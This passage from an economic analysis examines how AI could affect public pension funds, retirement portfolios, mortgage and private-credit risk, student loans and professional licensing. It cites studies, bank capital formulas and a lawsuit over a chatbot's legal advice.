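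They are also exposed to a small group of companies. The Equable Institute calculates that the 25 largest public funds had 8.6 percent of their assets in about 50 AI-related companies in early 2026. *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026) puts the total for state and local plans at $578 billion or more, with Nvidia as the largest holding. The true figure is probably higher, because these counts miss much of what plans own through private equity and outside managers. In *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?* (Royal, 2026), Equable's director, Anthony Randazzo, says that some plans don't regularly report which shares they own.

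Nvidia's shares lost 47 percent of their value in the fall of 2026. The stake held by CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, fell from about $11 billion to $5.8 billion, a loss of only about 1 percent of the fund.

If every AI company's shares halved, the example plan would lose about $255 million, which would raise its shortfall by a quarter and its yearly payment by about $19 million. The full effect would take several years to appear, because actuaries commonly phase in investment losses over about five years and then give employers another 15 to 20 years to repay them. In *US Public Pension Market Volatility Exposure Remains High* (2025), Fitch Ratings expects a market shock to put the most pressure on governments whose pension debts and fixed costs are already high.

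An AI bust would probably hurt other shares too. When markets fell after the conflict in the Middle East escalated in March 2026, the funded ratio of the 100 largest public plans dropped from 87.0 to 83.7 percent in one month, according to Milliman's *Public Pension Funding Index April 2026* (2026). If AI shares alone lost half their value, the ratio would fall by about as much.

A long slump would do much more. *Market Concentration and the Case for Deliberate Exposure* (2026), by the investment consultant Meketa, points out that large American shares returned almost nothing in the decade after the dot-com peak, the last time so few companies made up so much of the market. If two fifths of a plan's money earned nothing for ten years and the rest earned 7 percent, its investments would end up 23 percent smaller than planned.

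Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Florida's pension sells $3.4B of stocks over AI concentration fears* that Florida's $233 billion fund moved $3.4 billion from shares to fixed income because it worried about depending on a few AI companies. The sale covered only 1.5 percent of the fund, and it gives up some of the gains that would offset a shrinking payroll if AI succeeded.

How much of its pension fund's shares a state should sell depends on where its taxes come from. In California, an AI bust would cut income tax revenue and raise the state's pension bill at the same time. Other states could not easily help, because the largest funds hold much the same investments, as Randazzo argues in *The Same Bet, A Thousand Times*.

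### A salary as a bond

Financial economists often treat a person's future salary as an asset she already owns. It resembles a bond because it pays a fairly steady amount every year. At an interest rate of 3 percent, 30 more years of the analyst's $150,000 salary are worth about $2.9 million today. If she has $100,000 in her retirement account, nearly all her wealth is in this bond-like asset, so the usual advice is to put the account into shares and move some of it into bonds as she gets older and has fewer paychecks ahead of her. Many retirement funds do this automatically.

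The advice changes if AI could cut her salary to $60,000. Her future pay would lose about $1.8 million in value just as AI companies were doing well. AI shares would therefore work as insurance, but $100,000 of them would have to become worth almost 19 times as much to cover her loss. A colleague who has $1 million saved and is five years from retirement would lose about $410,000, which a 41 percent rise in her shares would cover.

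Fortune (2026) quotes an investor who makes much the same point, that AI could be "actually great" for older people if it keeps share prices rising. It also warns that a young employee of an AI company may depend on the same boom for her job, bonus and savings. She should own fewer AI shares than the analyst, but her employer pays her in them.

Chang, Hong and Karabarbounis (2017), in *Labor-Market Uncertainty and Portfolio Choice Puzzles*, give a reason for young people to avoid shares altogether. Young people take far less investment risk than is optimal in standard models. The paper attributes this gap to the uncertainty of early careers, when people change jobs often, face a high risk of unemployment and can't know where their careers will lead. Someone who may need her savings next year can't afford to see them halve. If AI makes careers less predictable, that is a reason to hold cash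 and bonds.

*Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Risk and Household Portfolio Choice*, a 2026 Cambridge working paper, adds AI to an existing debate among economists about whether pay and share prices move together. Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007) assumed that wages and dividends keep pace over the long run, so a young worker's future pay behaves like shares and she should own few shares or none. Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008) instead estimated that in the United States, good news for shares tends to be bad news for the value of future wages.

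If AI replaced skilled workers and made its owners rich, shares would rise as wages fell, the pattern Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh describe, and a skilled worker's shares would be good insurance. If AI raised wages and profits together, she would hardly need insurance. The worst case for her, as for California's budget, is AI that is useful but cheap, because her salary and her AI shares would fall together.

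### Spreading ownership through retirement accounts

Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues want governments to help more households build savings, so that people who lose pay to AI also receive some of its profits. They would target people who own little and workers with poor social insurance coverage, such as the self-employed in some countries. Countries with low household savings, weak benefits or aging populations would gain most.

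Where people already save a lot, the proposal would allow early withdrawals of perhaps a third of an account, but only after the government declared a large, lasting rise in unemployment. After 20 years, the analyst could take out about $165,000, enough to cover the gap between her old and new salaries for less than two years. The withdrawal would reduce her savings at retirement by about 30 percent. If the government made the declaration during a market crash, she would also have to sell at low prices.

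The harder problem is that many exposed workers have little to save. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) count 6.1 million Americans, mostly clerical and administrative workers, who are highly exposed to AI and would struggle to adapt. If the call-center agent on $35,000 saved 3 percent of her pay for 30 years at a 5 percent return, she would have about $70,000, or two years' pay. Even if AI doubled the value of her shares just before she retired, she would gain only another two years' pay. If she lost her job to AI in the first few years, she would have almost nothing invested when the gains came.

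## Is a professional salary still a safe basis for a loan?

In the United States, a professional salary has so far remained a safe basis for a loan. Borrowers in well-off areas mostly pay their mortgages on time, and missed payments have risen mainly among people with lower incomes. But lenders judge a borrower by her current salary and credit history, so they would not learn that her occupation had lost its value until she stopped earning.

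A pension plan can raise next year's contribution rate if its members' pay falls, but a lender cannot raise the payments on an existing fixed-rate mortgage, and would gain nothing by doing so if the borrower's income had dropped.

### What a lender checks

Suppose the analyst earning $150,000 buys a $500,000 home. She puts down 20 percent and borrows $400,000 for 30 years at 6.5 percent, which costs about $2,530 a month. Property tax and insurance bring her housing costs to $3,300, and a car loan and a student loan add $700. These payments total $4,000 of her $12,500 monthly income, a debt-to-income ratio of 32 percent, which most lenders would accept easily.

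A mortgage lender looks at a borrower's recent pay stubs and tax forms, usually wants two years of work history, and checks with her employer shortly before the sale that she still works there. It also buys her credit score, which summarizes how she has handled past debts. The score leaves out her income and occupation.

American law has required some of this since the financial crisis of 2008. Under the ability-to-repay rule, a lender must make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay. It has to consider eight things:

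1. her income or assets
2. her employment status
3. the monthly payment on the loan
4. the payment on any other loan secured by the same home
5. property tax, insurance and similar costs
6. her other debts, including alimony and child support
7. her debt-to-income ratio, or the money she has left after paying her debts
8. her credit history

The official commentary on the rule excuses a lender if the borrower later loses her job and nobody could reasonably have foreseen this from her application. If the application says she plans to retire within a year, the lender has to take that into account, but a forecast that AI will replace financial analysts isn't part of her application.

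Fannie Mae, one of the two government-controlled companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages, requires income that is likely to continue. If the income has a known end date, the lender must confirm that it will last at least three more years. A salary has no end date, so the lender can normally assume it will continue.

Lenders have had good reasons to treat a professional salary as a safe basis for a loan. *A Mathematical Method for Deriving the Relative Effect of Serviceability* (2011), a paper on modeling mortgage risk, suggests treating a young professional's income as more likely to rise than fall, and a self-employed borrower's income as less certain in both directions.

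If AI replaces the analyst and her next job pays $60,000, her $4,000 of monthly costs will take 80 percent of her pretax pay. After those costs and federal taxes, she will have about $200 a month left for food and everything else. No mainstream lender would have approved the loan at that salary.

### The thinnest cushion for the safest borrowers

Banks must fund part of every loan with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses before depositors do. Under the international Basel rules, large banks can use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. For a mortgage, the minimum capital per dollar lent is

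L × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − p]

Here p is the chance of default within a year, L is the share of the loan the bank loses in a default, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. R is fixed at 0.15 and represents how strongly borrowers' finances move together. The formula gives the loss in a year so bad that it should happen once in a thousand years, minus the loss the bank expects in an ordinary year.

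The table applies it to the $400,000 loan, assuming the bank loses 20 percent of the loan in a default. The last two columns show what happens if the chance of default doubles.

| Yearly chance of default | Capital required | Capital if the chance doubles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,500 | $2,600 | 69% |
| 1% | $8,000 | $12,500 | 56% |
| 5% | $21,100 | $29,100 | 38% |

Banks hold very little capital against a loan to a borrower with a safe job and a perfect record, and the requirement for that loan is also the most sensitive, in percentage terms, to an error in estimating her risk. The formula uses the same correlation, R, for every mortgage, so it cannot represent a shock that hits analysts and lawyers together but not electricians.

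This applies more to Europe than to the United States. American banks have generally had to count an ordinary first mortgage at half its value regardless of the borrower's credit score, so the minimum capital for this loan is $16,000. But the capital rules for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require less for borrowers with high scores.

French banks lend mainly on the stability of the borrower's income, and BNP Paribas credits this practice for the low capital requirements that the banks' models produce. Repayment records support the practice, as less than 2 percent of French home loans were non-performing between mid-2023 and the fall of 2025. France also limits debt payments to 35 percent of the borrower's current income and loan terms to 25 years, though banks can make exceptions for a fifth of their lending, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

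### The Safe-Tail Paradox

Hurlin and Pérignon (2026), in *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, argue that the borrowers whom banks' scoring models rate as safest are also the most exposed to losing income because of AI. Scoring models give high ratings to people with high pay and stable jobs because such people have rarely defaulted. These people also tend to do office work that AI can do. AI could therefore concentrate credit risk in the mortgages against which banks hold the least capital.

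The two French economists designed a stress test, a calculation of how a bank would fare under bad conditions. It estimates, borrower by borrower, how AI could reduce people's ability to repay through job loss and lower wages. They applied it to a portfolio of invented borrowers whose characteristics match the French mortgage market. As AI spreads in the test, capital requirements rise six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest.

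If the sixfold gap compares percentage increases, the capital formula explains only a little of it. In the table, when everyone's chance of default doubles, the percentage increase in the capital requirement for the safest loan is less than twice that for the riskiest. Most of the gap would then have to come from the link between good credit scores and AI exposure.

A much larger percentage rise can still be a small amount of money. If the capital requirement rose by 60 percent for the safest loan in the table and by 10 percent for the riskiest, the bank would need about $900 more for the first and $2,100 more for the second. A higher requirement means that the bank must hold more in reserve in case borrowers default, not that it has lost money.

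The larger weakness is that the study has no data on real defaults. Its invented portfolio can reproduce how income, jobs and scores are related in France, but it assumes how many exposed people lose pay. So far, American employers have mostly kept experienced workers in exposed jobs, so a test that treated their exposure as a danger would have been wrong about most of them since 2022. French borrowers also have more generous unemployment insurance than Americans, which gives them longer to find new work.

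Banks already take AI into account when they lend to companies. Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026), in *Headwind or tailwind?*, studied how lenders in four large euro-area economies estimated the default risk of private firms. After the release of ChatGPT, banks lowered their estimates by about 5 percent for firms in industries highly exposed to AI, and by less if the firm employed a lot of labor. So banks expect AI to help these companies on balance. Part of that help may come from needing fewer staff, and workers who lose their jobs could struggle to repay their mortgages, perhaps to the same banks.

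### Who is missing payments now?

Missed mortgage payments are rising in the poorest parts of the United States but remain low in the richest, where the Safe-Tail Paradox would predict a rise. *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (2026), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, sorts American zip codes into four groups by income. In the poorest group, the share of mortgage debt newly falling at least 90 days behind rose from about 0.5 percent a year in 2021 to nearly 3 percent in late 2025, while in the richest group it stayed low. The national rate was about 1.3 percent in 2025, compared with more than 8 percent around the Great Recession.

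Newer data show the same division. In the third quarter of 2026, 4.42 percent of home loans were at least one payment behind, up from 3.99 percent a year earlier, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association survey summarized in McBride's *MBA* (2026).

| Type of mortgage | Share behind on payments | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.73% | +0.11 points |
| Guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | 5.00% | +0.50 points |
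| Insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) | 11.74% | +0.96 points |

FHA borrowers usually have smaller down payments and lower credit scores. The association blames the increase on falling savings, growing debts of other kinds and wages that lag behind inflation. It also mentions that the government has withdrawn pandemic relief measures, so some of the increase may have little to do with jobs.

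The New York Fed's report for the same quarter was fairly reassuring. About 5 percent of household debt was troubled, which Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, describes as consistent with conditions before the pandemic. A large majority of recent mortgages went to people with credit scores above 760 (McBride, 2026, *Q3 NY Fed Report*).

Nobody has shown that AI caused any of these missed payments. The European Central Bank is more worried about poorer borrowers for now. Its *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns that weaker demand for labor may strain vulnerable households, but describes property markets as broadly stable.

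Job loss leads to missed payments. In the New York Fed's analysis, serious delinquency rose by nearly 0.6 percentage points over a year in the counties where unemployment had climbed most, and by about 0.2 points where it had been steady or falling. TBBW's *If AI Replaces White-Collar Jobs, It Will Create a Chain Reaction* cites a Philadelphia Fed study that found average default rates of 8.5 percent among unemployed borrowers and 2.4 percent among employed ones.

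Most unemployed borrowers therefore don't default. At these rates, the overall default rate would be 3.0 percent if one borrower in ten were out of work and 3.6 percent if one in five were, both far from a repeat of 2008. But the underlying rates come from borrowers who mostly expected to find a similar job, and an analyst whose occupation has shrunk may not expect to.

### Savings, relief and home equity

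Three things keep an unemployed or badly paid homeowner out of default, and they protect her for different lengths of time.

Professionals whose pay falls can draw on savings before they miss a loan payment. On $60,000, the analyst has $200 a month left after taxes and debts. If she needs $2,000 a month to live on, she is short by $1,800, and savings of $40,000 would last about 22 months. Her lender would see a perfect payment record during that time. Arrears among professionals would therefore appear long after their pay had fallen, so the good payment record of well-off areas today is weak evidence about job losses in the past year or two.

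The lender can also grant forbearance, which lets her pause payments for some months and make them up later. That is enough if she finds another job at about her old salary. If her pay cut lasts, the lender can change the loan's terms. After five years she owes about $374,000. Spreading that over 40 new years at the same interest rate would cut her payment from $2,530 to about $2,190, but her monthly costs would still take 73 percent of her pay.

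Her remaining option is to sell the house. If she can sell it for what she paid, she can repay the loan, cover selling costs of 6 percent, and keep nearly $100,000. A sale would cover the debt unless the price had fallen more than about 20 percent below what she paid. *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016) found that once a home had gained enough value, job market conditions hardly affected whether its owner kept up with the loan.

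So the lender usually gets its money back even if the analyst's career is over, though she may lose her home.

Anderson and Kogler, of the mortgage analytics firm RiskSpan, tested this protection on $196 billion of American home loans that fall outside the "qualified mortgage" category, many of them to self-employed people. They applied the rise in unemployment and fall in house prices from the 2008 crisis to the cities with the most AI-exposed jobs, such as Washington, Boston, San Francisco and Seattle. In this scenario, defaults over the life of the loans rose from 3.6 to 7.4 percent, and losses from 0.5 to 2.2 percent.

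Defaults about doubled, but losses more than quadrupled, because the drop in house prices raised lenders' losses on each default from 14 cents per dollar to about 30. The default rate rose to only 2.24 percent among borrowers who owed at most 40 percent of their home's value, compared with 12.62 percent among those who owed more than 80 percent. RiskSpan sells credit models, so it benefits if lenders worry about this. Anderson and Kogler also chose the size of the shock, so their results show what such a shock would do but not whether AI will cause one.

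### When the neighbors lose income too

The analyst's equity protects her only if somebody can afford to buy her house. The mortgage part of CitriniResearch's imaginary 2028 memo centers on this problem. Its borrowers have credit scores around 780, made 20 percent down payments and documented their incomes properly. Then well-paid jobs disappear. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. Families like hers keep up their mortgage payments by cutting other spending, drawing down retirement accounts and borrowing on credit cards, until some can no longer pay. House prices fall 11 percent in a year in San Francisco and 9 percent in Seattle, because the likely buyers have the same kinds of jobs as the sellers.

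Even in this scenario, there is no full mortgage crisis by June 2028. Delinquencies are rising but are still well below their 2008 level, and the firm is worried about what could happen after that.

After an 11 percent drop, the analyst and most people who bought several years ago would still have equity. The drop would hurt recent buyers with small down payments, but it would take further falls of about the same size before ordinary prime borrowers owed more than their homes were worth. In the memo, layoffs of white-collar workers also begin in early 2026, whereas the unemployment rate of older graduates fell over the year to November.

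Lenders and housing specialists interviewed by WTOP soon after the memo appeared were less worried. Michael Merritt, who manages troubled loans at the bank BOK Financial, said lenders have "more tools in our tool belt today" than in earlier crises. Greg Willett, an economist at a company that insures rental leases, expected entry-level workers to lose their jobs first and many of them to move in with their parents. Jeffrey Taylor of the consultancy Mphasis Digital Risk thought a spike in unemployment was unlikely to change how lenders calculate debt-to-income ratios. That may reassure loan applicants, but it doesn't address the concern that the ratios miss the risk of job loss.

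In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, Bloch (2026) answered CitriniResearch with an imaginary memo of his own, in which unemployment is 3.1 percent on the same day in 2028. He argues that fears like theirs rest on assumptions about technology and jobs that have been wrong every time for two centuries. Korinek and Juelfs's objection applies here too, since earlier machines always left some work that only people could do.

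Chen (2026) models much the same process mathematically in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. In the model, companies replace staff with AI to save money. Workers spend most of what they earn, and owners of capital spend less of each dollar, so total spending falls. Other companies then sell less, their profits shrink, and they replace more staff to recover. New kinds of work counteract this. Depending on how quickly AI replaces staff and new work appears, labor's share of income holds steady, settles at a lower level, or falls toward zero.

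Chen connects this loop to mortgages with a formula for the chance that a borrower defaults:

Φ(−ln(r) / σ)

where r is income divided by debt payments and σ is how much income varies, set at 0.20. For a typical prime borrower Chen uses an r of 1.5, which gives a default rate of 2.1 percent. After a lasting 20 percent pay cut it is 18.1 percent, and after a 30 percent cut, 40.3 percent.

These figures are alarming mainly because they start from an r of 1.5, at which debt payments take two thirds of the borrower's income. Few lenders would approve such a loan. The analyst's r is about 3.1.

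| Lasting pay cut | Chen's borrower | The analyst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | Below 0.01% |
| 20% | 18.1% | Below 0.01% |
| 30% | 40.3% | Below 0.01% |
| 60% | Over 99% | 13% |

The figures for the analyst are too low because the formula puts all her income toward debt and leaves none for food or taxes. Still, with an ordinary debt load she could take a 20 or 30 percent pay cut and stay in her home. Prime mortgages would fail in large numbers only if professionals lost their occupations or most of their pay.

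Chen calls the paper a stress test, not a forecast, and says a crisis would occur only if income losses last and hit many similar borrowers at once, and lenders can't or won't change the loans. Local downturns can cut house prices sharply without causing a national crisis. Prices fell about 40 percent in Detroit when its car industry shrank and about 30 percent in Houston after the 1980s oil bust. Chen's evidence that AI lowers pay is weak. Wages in exposed occupations grew more slowly than in less exposed ones from 2019 to 2023, but this was also true from 2015 to 2019, and the difference between the two periods isn't statistically significant.

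A central bank would normally break such a loop by cutting interest rates. CitriniResearch argues that lower rates can't make an analyst worth hiring again, but they would support demand for other people's work and lower the payments of homeowners who could refinance. The economists Fornaro and Wolf expect rate cuts to help only up to a point, because weak demand may push the rate the economy needs below zero. They would add employment subsidies and labor tax cuts. A general fall in prices would hurt the analyst, as it would the federal government, because her debt would not shrink with her pay.

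### Loans to software companies

Some business loans, like loans made against a salary, rely on the borrower's income continuing. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses, have financed many purchases of software companies on the assumption that customers will renew their subscriptions every year. In CitriniResearch's memo, some customers lay off staff and cancel the software those people used, others build their own with AI, and the software companies default on their loans.

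In February 2026, strategists at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that up to 13 percent of American private credit could default if AI disrupted corporate borrowers aggressively, compared with 8 percent of leveraged loans (bank-arranged loans to companies with a lot of debt) and 4 percent of high-yield bonds (Bloomberg Law, *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for AI*, 2026). If lenders recovered half of the defaulted money, private credit would lose about 6.5 percent. That would hurt investors, but it is much less than the losses required for CitriniResearch's story to happen.

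In the European Central Bank's own exercise in May, banks lost at most 1.3 percent of their equity, Insurance Journal (2026) reports, because their loans to private credit funds are small and are repaid before other investors are paid. Insurers lost the most in total, and pension funds the most relative to their size. A wave of software defaults could therefore reduce the analyst's retirement savings. Chen adds that private credit was fragile before AI, so a rise in interest rates could cause the same defaults.

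### Student loans

A student loan has no collateral, so the lender relies on the student's future pay. The US government, which makes most of these loans, charges all undergraduates the same interest rate whatever they study. Bankruptcy rarely cancels the debt. If AI lowers the value of a degree, the loss falls on the graduate, the government or both, depending on the repayment plan.

A new graduate who owes $60,000 at 7 percent would pay about $465 a month on a fixed 20-year plan, whether she earned $80,000 as a junior analyst or $40,000 selling phones. For loans made since July 2026, the main alternative is the Repayment Assistance Plan, under which borrowers pay between 1 and 10 percent of their income, at a rate that rises with income. The junior analyst would pay 7 percent, or about $467 a month, and the phone seller 3 percent, or $100 a month.

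Interest on the phone seller's debt is $350 a month. She pays $100, and the government waives the other $250 and takes $50 a month off what she owes. If her income never changed, she would pay $36,000 over 30 years, and the government would then cancel the remaining $42,000. When a graduate's career goes badly, she pays less and taxpayers cover the rest, while the government may also be collecting less tax from wages.

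Serious delinquency on student loans fell in the third quarter of 2026, according to Derby. Conditions for new graduates are harder, even with some of the degrees that once looked safest. Anderson and Kogler cite October 2024 figures of 7.5 percent unemployment among computer engineering graduates and 4.1 percent in the general population.

Pricing loans by field of study can be risky. Purdue University used to offer students money in return for a share of their later pay, and it asked engineers for a smaller share than English majors. It based those shares on what earlier graduates had earned, which may not predict what later graduates will earn. Mortgage scoring models use the same evidence.

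### Should a lender ask what you do?

According to HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*, Hurlin and Pérignon want banks to include each occupation's exposure to AI in their stress tests. A bank that did this could see how many of its mortgages depend on analysts' salaries in one city before any of those borrowers missed a payment.

Better scoring models wouldn't necessarily detect that professional salaries had become less secure. Fraisse and Hurlin (2024), in *Modèles internes des banques pour le calcul du capital réglementaire (IRB)*, conclude that machine learning could make banks' default models more accurate and in some cases reduce the capital they need, though the results are hard to interpret. But a model trained on decades in which professionals kept their jobs would still rate them as safe borrowers.

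Lenders often lack good data on borrowers' occupations. Anderson and Kogler used the property's location instead because occupation records were too incomplete. Location is a crude substitute, since it makes a nurse in San Francisco look as risky as a programmer there.

Using occupation in individual lending decisions raises a fairness problem. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and 200 of the women but only 50 of the men have clerical jobs. A bank worried about AI approves half of the clerical workers and 80 percent of everyone else, so it approves 74 percent of the women and 78.5 percent of the men. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) sets out tests for cases like this. The bank fails "statistical parity", which requires equal approval rates for women and men. If occupation is treated as a relevant characteristic, the bank passes "conditional statistical parity",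 which requires equal rates only among women and men who share such characteristics.

The tests can't settle whether occupation is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or race, but not by occupation. A clerical worker who had paid her bills for years could reasonably complain if a bank turned her down because of a forecast about her occupation, especially since the forecasts have so far predicted poorly which experienced workers lose their jobs. If many banks refused loans to people in the same occupations, they could also cause the fall in house prices they feared.

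Regulators could avoid much of this by testing a bank's whole portfolio and asking for more capital overall. The bank might still charge clerical workers more, but no formula would require it to.

A blunter measure is to stop models from producing very low capital requirements. The new "output floor" in the Basel rules will eventually prevent a bank's total requirement from falling below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. For mortgages, that formula depends largely on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, so it doesn't require predicting whose job is safe. The floor also makes credit more expensive. In *Crédit en zone euro*, a BNP Paribas analysis, Humblot (2026) finds that the floor seems to affect home loans most, but that only one euro-area bank in ten planned to change its lending criteria because of the new rules.

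Lenders could also test each borrower against a lower income. Canada already makes lenders check whether borrowers could afford a higher interest rate, usually two percentage points above the actual one. Banque du Canada's *G2* (2024) reports that testing all home-purchase loans this way improved credit quality and helped borrowers cope with the rise in rates in 2022 and 2023, while slowing the growth of credit and house prices. Two extra points would add about $550 to the analyst's monthly payment. A borrower who passes that test could also take a pay cut of about 12 percent and stay within the same debt ratio. But for her loan to be safe on an income of $60,000, the analyst would have had to buy a house for well under half the price.

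### Sharing the risk after the loan is made

Income-based repayment could in principle work for mortgages as well as student loans. A lender could agree to cut the analyst's payments in proportion to any fall in her pay and charge her a higher rate in good years. But people who expected a pay cut would be the most eager to sign up, and a private lender can't check incomes as easily as a tax authority can, which is why Britain collects most student loan repayments through the payroll tax system. A mortgage lender would need the government's help, and probably its money if many incomes fell at once.

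Payment insurance leaves the loan unchanged and covers the installments for a limited time after a layoff. Suppose a policy pays the analyst's $3,300 of monthly housing costs for up to a year, and 1 percent of customers claim the full amount each year. The insurer needs about $33 a month from each customer, before its own costs. If AI raises claims to 4 percent, the insurer needs $132, and it can't collect the difference from people who have already stopped paying premiums. Insurers can spread the risk of illness or fire across customers because these rarely affect everyone at once. Layoffs across a whole occupation would affect many customers together, so insurers would probably raise prices or stop selling policies to analysts just as analysts began to want them.

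British banks had to pay tens of billions of pounds in compensation for selling payment protection insurance to people who didn't need it or could never have claimed on it.

Like unemployment benefits, the policy would stop paying once the analyst took the $60,000 job. Wage insurance without the old program's limits would pay her $3,750 a month before tax, slightly more than her housing costs. It would end after two years, and she would still have to sell her home unless her pay had recovered.

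## What does professional licensing do when expert advice is cheap?

Professional licensing stops AI companies from selling certain services directly, which slows the fall in a profession's pay. It does much less to protect members of the profession from each other, because a lawyer who uses AI can take work from one who doesn't. The $150,000 analyst has no license to protect her pay, since nobody needs one to write reports about companies. An accountant needs a license to sign audits, so AI can do much of her work but cannot legally sign for her.

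Licensing has spread far beyond law and medicine. About 5 percent of American workers needed a license in the early 1950s, compared with almost 22 percent in 2019, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing*.

### Two explanations for licensing

Economists who defend licensing point out that buyers often know too little to tell good work from bad. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that patients can't judge medical care and have to rely on doctors' training and ethics. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how such ignorance can drive good sellers out of a market. Suppose half of all accountants do careful work worth $200 an hour and half do careless work worth $100. Clients who can't tell them apart will pay at most $150. If careful accountants need $180 to stay in business, they leave, and clients who realize this will pay only $100. An exam that keeps careless accountants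 out can prevent this. But Hayne Leland warned in 1979 that a profession allowed to set its own standard will tend to set it too high.

Milton Friedman thought that professions used licenses mainly to limit competition and keep their own pay high. Data from American medicine give this view some support. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports that the US population grew 50 percent between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew only 34 percent. There were 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025.

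Both explanations can be true of the same law. The blog compares licensing to alcohol bans, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because the bans made smuggling profitable.

AI weakens the case for licensing people, because a client can now ask an AI to check her accountant's work. But she may be no better at judging the AI than at judging the accountant, so Akerlof's argument about buyers who can't judge quality applies to the AI as well.

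### What licenses do to pay and quality

*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) uses surveys from 44 countries to estimate that licensed workers earn 6 to 19 percent more than similar workers without a license. Part of this gap may exist because more capable people are more likely to get licenses.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, reduce that problem by comparing the same occupation across states, such as dental assisting, which Minnesota licenses and Wisconsin does not. They find that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent but cuts employment by 29 percent. Customers are willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offsets about 80 percent of the price increase. Licensing reduces the occupation's total benefit to workers and customers by about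 12 percent, and workers bear most of the loss because they spend so long qualifying.

These results come from occupations that only some states license, so they provide little direct evidence about doctors and lawyers. Kleiner and Soltas find that customers value licenses more in occupations that more states license. They extrapolate that pattern to occupations that every state licenses and estimate that a license there raises customers' willingness to pay by 50 percent, enough to make licensing worthwhile. They can't measure this effect directly in medicine because no state leaves it unlicensed for comparison.

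Direct evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. American states and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) finds that the licenses cut deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 percent. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) finds that customers on a large website for hiring home-improvement workers cared more about reviews than licenses. States with stricter licensing rules had higher prices but no happier customers. Customer satisfaction is an imperfect measure of quality, though, because customers can judge a paint job more easily than the wiring behind a wall.

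The bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass, seems to make only a modest difference to misconduct. In the 1980s, four states began to require it of all law graduates. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, finds that lawyers admitted without the exam received public sanctions about as often as the others for ten years, and that the differences were modest after twenty. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* finds no effect on misconduct in Wisconsin, which still admits graduates of its own law schools without the exam. But few clients report a badly drafted contract, so disciplinary records miss a lot of poor work.

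The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing laws, concludes in *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many* that most studies show little gain in quality or safety. Midwives are an important exception because their mistakes could kill, and expectant mothers couldn't easily tell which midwives were competent. Prescribing drugs is more like midwifery than house painting in these respects.

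### Four things in one license

A license to practice law combines four things:

1. Knowledge. The lawyer has studied the subject and passed an exam.
2. A duty to the client. She must keep the client's secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and act on the client's behalf.
3. Someone to hold responsible. The client can sue her, and a court or disciplinary board can take away her license.
4. Exclusive rights. Nobody without a license may sell the same service.

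AI makes expert knowledge cheap, but the other parts of professional licensing still depend on the license holder, because an AI company does not automatically owe its customers the duties a lawyer owes clients.

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that licensing laws don't define what a professional's signature means if someone or something else did the thinking. Suppose an accounting firm charges $50,000 for an audit that AI could do for $2,000, with a partner reviewing and signing it for another $1,000. If one audit in 200 leads to a claim of $1 million, the firm also needs $5,000 per audit to cover claims. Competition could cut the price to about $8,000, most of which would pay for the firm's responsibility for errors. Licensing would still let only accountants sell audits, but they would earn far less from each one.

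Professional bodies have mostly applied their existing duties to lawyers who use AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover checking AI output, confidentiality, client consent and fees. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. If AI cuts a ten-hour job to one hour, the bill falls by 90 percent unless the lawyer switches to a fixed fee.

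### When a chatbot gives legal or medical advice

Several lawsuits now concern whether a company breaks licensing laws when its chatbot does professional work. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish 2026) describes the most closely watched case, in Illinois. A woman settled a disability claim with an insurer and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. The insurer says that ChatGPT agreed that he had "gaslit" her, and that she fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to write more than 60 court filings, one with an invented citation.

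The insurer, Nippon Life, is suing OpenAI for practicing law without a license and for interfering with the settlement. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice and lacks the knowledge and intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it trained and sold.

Illinois has two laws that could apply, and they fit the two explanations for licensing fairly well. The older one bars unlicensed people from practicing law, and in 1841 the state's supreme court defended it as protecting clients from the mistakes of "pretenders". The other, from 1917, bars corporations from selling legal services, and it came after companies had begun competing with lawyers for routine business. Nippon Life sued OpenAI under the older law, although the 1917 law seems a better fit for a company. So even if OpenAI wins, someone else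 could sue under the 1917 law.

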